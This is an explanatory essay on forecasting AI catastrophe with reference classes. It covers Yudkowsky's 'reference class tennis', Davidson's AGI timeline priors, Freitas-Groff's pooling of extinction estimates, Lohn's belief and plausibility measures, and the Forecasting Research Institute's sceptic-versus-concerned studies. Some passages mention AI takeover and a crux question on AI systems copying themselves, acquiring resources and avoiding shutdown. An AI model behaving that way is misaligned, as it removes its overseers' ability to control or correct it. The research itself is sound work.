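Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any reference class fits AI well enough to be much use. His essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* begins with a case where the outside view works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Researchers also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and the students said one day before the deadline. Their past record was clearly a better guide than their plans. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

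Yudkowsky was replying to a commenter called taw, who had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. Robin Hanson had classed the same event with the beginnings of farming and industry, and so expected another jump in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, after which very little went on as before. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Nobody can tell until afterwards whether AI will transform the world from one laboratory, as the comparison with the origin of life suggests, or whether nothing will happen and the discussion will have resembled the prophecies of Daniel.

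Yudkowsky later gave three marks by which to recognise the game:

1. There are many possible classes, and everybody has a different favourite.
2. AI differs from the members of each class more than they differ from one another.
3. People name their class in order to end the argument.

AI's dissimilarity to the other members of a reference class is a more serious objection than the use of reference classes to end arguments, since a forecaster can cite a class and still keep discussing the question. The dissimilarity matters most for narrow classes, whose members are much alike. In a broad class that includes gunpowder, hydrogen bombs and engineered viruses, the members differ so much that AI would hardly stand out. But the average of such a mixed class is a poor guide to any one member.

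Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to stop the discussion, since he had spent more time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop it, but thought he had in one post. Hanson placed inside and outside views on a continuum. Near the outside end, people reason from surface features that have proved useful before, such as an economy's growth rate. Near the inside end, they use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain what the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had predicted with them. He also warned that people always find reasons why their own case is an exception, as investors did when they decided that the old rules no longer applied to internet companies.

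Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious class for a first meeting was earlier meetings between societies on Earth. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extend the trend in those meetings, which he took to have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and conclude that the aliens would be very peaceful. He didn't believe this conclusion, but used it to argue that people search for a class that supports what they already think. The exchange also shows that two forecasters who agree on a list of cases can still reach opposite conclusions if one uses the average and the other uses the trend.

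Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes than pick a reference class, even if that yields only weak, vague predictions. One reader replied that this also puts AI in a reference class, that of things people predict best by ignoring reference classes. Reasoning about causes has a track record too. The experts in Tetlock's first forecasting tournament did plenty of it, and their predictions were less accurate than those of simple rules.

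### Projects that only seemed unique

Bent Flyvbjerg, whose work on transport budgets made reference class forecasting a standard method, has since studied people's tendency to say that their project is like no other, which he calls uniqueness bias. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The risk of overspending by 76% or more was 37% for projects rated 10 and 1% for projects rated 1.

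The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that managers had rated 7 or higher, and found at least one for every project. One manager had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic. His company already ran the same program at nearly 1,000 other sites, but he explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

This is good evidence that people see uniqueness where there is none, but weaker evidence that the belief causes overruns. The managers answered after their projects had ended, and a project that went badly may seem more unusual in hindsight. The researchers think the belief usually comes first but admit that they can't rule out the reverse statistically. They found no significant link between the belief and either delays or the benefits projects delivered, though they had less data on both.

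Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that truly unique projects hardly exist. Even the leaders of the Apollo programme objected when people called it exceptional, because hundreds of earlier spaceflights had supplied the basic knowledge. Flyvbjerg himself made the mistake of treating a project as unique when a Swedish official asked him to help estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations. He said he couldn't help because no country had yet carried out such a programme. The official thought it made no sense that consultants' figures made the job look less risky than building roads and railways. Sweden adopted his proposal to use Flyvbjerg's transport data as a minimum, charge the nuclear industry on that basis, and raise the estimate as people learned more.

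These findings apply most directly to AI as a project. A company that promises a new data centre or a working safety method by a certain date is in much the same position as the Czech manager. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter version of the study, recommends breaking a project that has no close precedent into parts that do. Someone could do this with an argument about AI risk, for instance by counting how often companies have delayed a profitable product after their own staff warned them about it.

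They are less informative about what AI will do to the world. All 59 of the supposedly unique projects had precedents, so we can't learn from them how well reference classes work when there is no precedent. The finding also depends on how loosely people define a precedent. At one conference, managers decided that text messaging hadn't been unique, since the telegraph and the fax machine came first. By that standard, farming is a precedent for AI, and everything has a precedent.

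The bias also ran in one direction in these projects, because the managers were claiming to be exceptions to a record of overspending. In arguments about AI, each side claims an exception to the record it dislikes. Pessimists say AI is unlike earlier technologies, and optimists say it is unlike a new species. The Swedish official could use roads as a minimum because everyone he dealt with could see that dismantling reactors was riskier. People arguing about AI don't agree on whether it is riskier than, say, nuclear weapons.

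### Four classes and a date

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) drew on several reference classes to try to forecast when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT existed, and he deliberately ignored everything known about how AI systems worked or how close they seemed to AGI. The report is now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast.

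Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance. Counting each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt gives 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI in the following year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd.

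He therefore replaced that 50% with a much smaller starting chance, 1 in *X*. In the version he preferred, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* failures, works out as

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

If *X* is 300, the chance for the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. He used four reference classes to choose *X*. The third column of the table shows the formula's result for each class on its own.

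| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 8.9% | Weakly |
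| Notable conjectures in mathematics | About 1 in 170 | 6.4% | Least |

The mathematical conjectures supplied the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He assumed only two past cases of transforming society and thought that possibly neither was as large as AGI would be. He combined the four classes by judgment rather than with a formula. He decided that anything between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable, and settled on about 1 in 300.

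Davidson did use explicit weights for another question, what to count as an attempt. One can count growth in the total work that researchers have done, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, instead of years. Both were growing fast, so many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036. Using computing power raised his central estimate from 4% to 15%. He initially gave each of the three measures a weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI can't be built a weight of 10%. He then shifted weight towards whichever had best predicted the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

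Someone who distrusts this answer can see which judgements produced it and change them. The method of combining the four classes also makes little difference, because most of their estimates for 2036 are within a factor of three of one another.

### How the same classes give 3.75% and 0.03%

Freitas-Groff had a harder problem, because estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years differ by a factor of more than a thousand across his reference classes. The table shows two averages of the estimates within each class, followed by the overall results.

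| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
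| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Some of these reference classes are strange ways to estimate the risk of extinction. Most defects that lead to product recalls kill nobody, so the defect rate is relevant only if a serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Freitas-Groff calls the extrapolation from AI accidents a poor fit. He gives the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the rest.

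The two overall results differ by a factor of more than 100. An example with two classes, one implying a 10% risk and the other 0.001%, shows why. The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the probabilities, or about 5%. The geometric mean of odds first requires converting each probability to odds, by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.111 and 0.00001. The square root of their product is 0.00105, which converts back to a probability of about 0.1%.

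The next table keeps one class at 10% and changes the other.

| Other class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001% | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

When the reference classes give similar estimates, the rule for combining them makes little difference. When one figure is tiny, the geometric mean depends heavily on how tiny it is, though nobody has data that could distinguish 0.001% from 0.00001%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing each zero with the next lowest figure in its table. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because the low figure barely affects it. The answer is roughly the highest estimate multiplied by the weight you gave it.

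Each rule makes sense under a different assumption. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one class fits AI and you think each is equally likely to be that one. You then have an even chance of facing a 10% risk and an even chance of facing almost none, so the overall risk is about 5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends this method for someone who has heard from two experts and doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean is suitable if both figures are rough estimates of the same risk, each likely to be off by some multiple. The best guess is then somewhere in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

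The post *aggregating forecasts* connects each rule with a mathematical property. Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether you combine the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose researchers discover something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Updating both figures and then taking their geometric mean gives 1.0%, as does taking the mean first. With arithmetic pooling, which is a simple average, updating first gives 26% and averaging first gives 34%. Updating first also gives 34% if you give more weight to the class that predicted the discovery better. The advantage of arithmetic pooling is that the probabilities of separate outcomes still add up after averaging. If you average the forecasts for extinction by engineered disease, and do the same for extinction by any other route, the two averages add up to the average for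 extinction as a whole.

On large sets of ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean. But the forecasters answering those questions were mostly judging the same events from the same news, whereas reference classes are more like rival theories of what AI is. That favours the arithmetic mean, and so a figure nearer 4% than 0.03%. The 4% comes mostly from the weight that Freitas-Groff placed on the species class. If you think there is an even chance that AI will affect us as a newly capable species would, and accept 6.7% for that class, the other classes can't bring your arithmetic mean below 3.3%. A government that would pay for a precaution only if the risk were above 1% should buy it if it uses the arithmetic mean, but not if it uses the geometric mean.

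Freitas-Groff reasonably answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. By his count, the more people trust the comparison with humans and other animals, the more they should worry about AI. He offers his figures as a starting point for discussion, whereas Yudkowsky said taw's 0% was not one.

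### Choosing a model first

David Manheim, a superforecaster, argues for using several classes in *Multitudinous outside views*, but thinks that every class depends on a prior theory of how the world works. His example is the question of how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. A demographer would look at North Korean men aged 37, and a doctor might look at Kim's family, where his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist would look at dictators, or perhaps only at dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, though that narrower class has just one member.

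Manheim's best example is Tesla's share price, which was $1,800 in the summer of 2020 but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. The past year's prices were therefore a terrible guide to the next six months. Manheim instead used the prices of options, contracts that let investors bet on a share's future price, because they show how much investors expect the share price to move. He says he easily beat superforecasters on questions like this when they built their own models from historical prices.

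Readers complained that he hadn't explained how to choose between classes or weight them, and one offered $100 to anybody who could. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but not the real answer. Once you understand that share prices move more or less at random, you know to look up how much similar shares have moved, and exactly which shares you pick no longer matters much. This is probably the best advice available, but it helps least with AI. Economists tested their model of share prices on millions of trades, but there is no such model of what superhuman AI would do, and there is no options market in human survival.

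### Stars on a die

Another response is to stop squeezing so much uncertainty into a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting how much evidence there is on each side and how much is missing. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

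Suppose you have seen three of a die's six faces, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so Lohn sets your Belief in rolling a star at 1/6. As many as four might have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between these numbers reflects your uncertainty about the three hidden faces. If you went only by the faces you have seen, you would get a probability of 1/3.

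For AI, Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a probability, as it does for the die. He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The three numbers in the table for each group would produce those answers, but nobody asked either group for them. The last column instead splits the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes.

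| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if the unknown part is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 33% | 42% |
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

On these numbers, both groups see equally little evidence that AI will cause extinction. They differ over how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim the groups really thought this, and he suspects they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. But the example shows that two groups' probabilities can differ 250-fold even if they agree on how much evidence there is for danger.

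The last two columns also show how little an official may learn from a single probability. Someone who reports 25% could be a sceptic who splits the unknown part evenly or a worried person who uses Lohn's formula. Lohn sensibly recommends that anyone who asks an expert for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't, which takes little extra effort.

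The proposal still leaves the problem of how to combine estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20% certain. If neither has evidence against it and the rest is unknown, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He says his main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, not to measure it accurately.

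Officials still have to decide how much to spend on precautions, which is hard when the table gives the concerned group's Belief as 0.05% and its Plausibility as 99.85%. The narrowest class for AI is even less help because it has no members. It supplies no evidence for or against a catastrophe, and Lohn's formula becomes zero divided by zero. To get a probability, a forecaster needs evidence from a wider class or an argument about how AI works.

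## Why forecasters and AI specialists who hear the same arguments still disagree

The sceptical and concerned groups in Lohn's example were 22 real people who spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why half of them thought AI was about 250 times as dangerous as the other half did. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock helped to found, brought them together after a much larger exercise had left both sides' views roughly unchanged.

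### Four months of discussion

FRI ran the larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers gave them incentives to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. The table shows the median forecasts for AI, and its experts' column includes only AI specialists.

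| Outcome of AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (10% of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, but the gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

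Critics suggested the discussion hadn't been good enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly heard the arguments about extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might only build robot arms. One participant who thought people were underrating AI admitted they weren't prepared to explain why, after spending so long among people who already agreed.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

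The institute designed the 2023 project partly to answer these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several people in the concerned group also had strong public records as short-range forecasters,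 so the two groups didn't divide neatly into skilled forecasters and people who knew about AI.

The sceptics did more of the background work than the concerned participants. They read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position.

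The project defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. In such a collapse, the population stays below one million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's and excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
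|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't explain much of the change. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI since GPT-4's release, shortly before the project began. Another now gave more weight to the possibility of an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

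Only one of the six cited a base rate. This person had been reasoning from what happened to other human species after ours appeared, found evidence that the record was "substantially less bleak" than expected, and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%. One of the sceptics also changed their estimate because of a historical comparison, raising it from 0.4% to 1.1%. That person worried about a period in which AI systems are gaining control but don't yet clearly dominate, and likened it to the Thucydides Trap, the theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens an established one.

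Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the others moved so little. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side had written. Both groups knew, for instance, that sceptics think it very hard to kill everybody, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to make AI systems want what people want. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

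Their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median probabilities they gave for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on a few. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

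The question that would do most to reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar research group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom the question's effect was typical.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap (percentage points) |
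|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, as of 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, the two will be further apart than before, because the concerned participant will worry more and the sceptic will hardly react. They will move closer only if nothing turns up. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two cases by a compromise between the pair's probabilities, about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

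0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points,

or one point less than in 2023. On the logarithmic measure that they prefer, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

The figure is small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's forecast equals the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For the concerned participant, that is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, which comes to 22.9% again, so on average this participant doesn't expect to move towards the sceptic. The sceptic, who thinks the alarming result is less likely, expects the concerned participant to end up at about 21%. Similarly, somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a one in ten chance of learning something that raises it to 1%.

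Nobody found a question on which the two sides disagreed sharply about what will happen by 2030 but agreed on what it would mean. Such a question could still have closed most of the gap. Six questions made no difference to the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

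For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. People may assume that new evidence has appeared when someone whose reasoning they trust changes position, so this need not be blind loyalty. But it means that each group doubts the other's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

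### Slow change and displaced species

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this distrust to people's different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, in which the rapid extinction of humanity would be very surprising. The concerned participants started from what humans did to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. Participants also brought up the Industrial Revolution, past growth from new technologies, and the year 2000 bug. So even people who had thought hard about the question had much the same dispute over which class of past cases to use, which Yudkowsky called reference class tennis.

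Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill off humans, a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves. Each group's choice of reference class therefore determined which side it thought had to supply the proof.

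The two groups also used arguments with many steps differently. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned listed what would have to go right for it to survive. The participant called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If each list has five independent items, each with an even chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but each method assumes that one outcome will happen unless all five events occur, and multiplying the probabilities can't show which assumption is right.

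The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. The concerned were willing to rely on instrumental convergence, the usual name for Carlsmith's claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen before relying on it. One remarked that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". A concerned participant, asked to state the sceptics' case, wrote that long arguments built on vague concepts such as intelligence are often wrong "as a reference class", which implies that this one will fail like the rest. The suspicion is reasonable, but it has the same gap as the claim that predictions of doom always fail, because nobody in the project had counted how often such arguments turn out to be right.

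Several of the concerned replied that base rates don't help much with something as transformative as AI. But they still used the species comparison, so in practice they objected to some reference classes more than others. Sceptics could be equally selective. One doubted that an AI would hunt down every last person, arguing that nobody would bother to do that to cockroaches. The concerned answered that an AI might cause extinction as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

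The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Even within each group, people disagreed about what such growth would imply for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, often because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since people would have to be controlling AI fairly well to profit from it so much.

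### Nearly agreed by the year 3023

One participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of disasters caused by AI. These included extinction, the population falling by more than half, and misery so widespread that people rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these happening within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

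| When the first such disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expects the danger to come soon and then largely pass, while the sceptics expect it to be spread over centuries.

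The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But their answers differed widely when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Three sceptics said never.

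Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a delay of centuries. Many important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. Governments or companies might also decide not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but nobody would deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The sceptics thus accepted that AI's capabilities would advance rapidly but expected its power to grow slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The concerned group expected those capabilities to turn into power within decades.

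The two groups' totals over a thousand years are close partly because they combine different risks. For extinction that AI causes intentionally by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, 600 times as high. For a severe fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. The two groups may therefore have had quite different disasters in mind. Still, "sceptic" is a misleading name for people who see a 30% chance of something terrible. Several said they considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying.

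### Who took part, and how the questions changed the answers

The study can't show how far apart forecasters and AI specialists are in general, because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group's 25% is far above what AI experts had given in the tournament, which was 3% for extinction and 12% for a much milder catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI risk, also had a stake in the subject, and its staff helped choose the concerned group's members. With only 11 people in each group, small differences in the ranking of the questions may be due to chance.

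A more extreme example of selection comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who chose to attend a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded. Because of that condition, the figure is not an estimate of what is likely to happen.

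Individual answers could also change a great deal with the method. One sceptic who had put the risk at 0.2% worked through Carlsmith's steps and got about a hundredth of that. The sceptic had been "hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting 0%, and settled on 0.1%. The concerned group estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two large and escalating disasters by 2030. Their median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on almost the same question, which is below where most of them had started. Such forecasts are weak evidence about what would actually change someone's mind.

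The lack of movement led Rosenberg and colleagues to ask how far explicit argument shapes what people believe about AI risk. They suggest that professional training, personality, social incentives and outlooks that are hard to put into words may matter too. They noticed, for instance, that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines. But the project didn't measure personality, and both sides may have already heard most of the arguments, which would also explain why they failed to persuade each other.

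Stalemates of this kind are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields. About 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI project produced discussion and forecasts but no new evidence about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper that analyses debates about AI on a popular podcast, traces the dispute over existential risk to differing beliefs about what causes what. If that is right, experiments on how AI systems acquire their goals should change people's views more than another eight weeks of calls would.

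### A question probably settled early

At least one of the 2030 questions probably has an answer already, though no formal ruling seems to have appeared. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the answer to count as yes, a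 panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy must also agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI system. The panel would probably agree, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Judging by the participants' own forecasts, whether AI solves such a problem should hardly affect the argument about catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't.

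The deadline for the question about self-copying AI is the end of 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn by then whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks. Even if they do, Rosenberg and colleagues don't know how much a good forecast for 2030 should increase trust in the same person's forecast for 2100.

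## How accurate base-rate forecasts of AI have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check the participants' forecasts for the first time. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They forecast how well language models would score on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

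| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, a forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would have scored 1.91, and one who gave it 8.6% would have scored 1.67. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.5.

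If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. A forecaster who misjudged those improvements would have done badly on every question.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000.

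The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. The AI experts may have forecast better because they understood AI, or because experts generally expect their own field to advance quickly and AI happened to do so.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions also favour Scott Alexander's rock. The median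 of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

### Counting events and measuring change

A base rate of events is how often something has happened, such as the number of coups per decade. A base rate of change is how fast a quantity has been changing, such as a 10% yearly fall in a price. Forecasters can call either one "the outside view", but the two can lead to very different forecasts.

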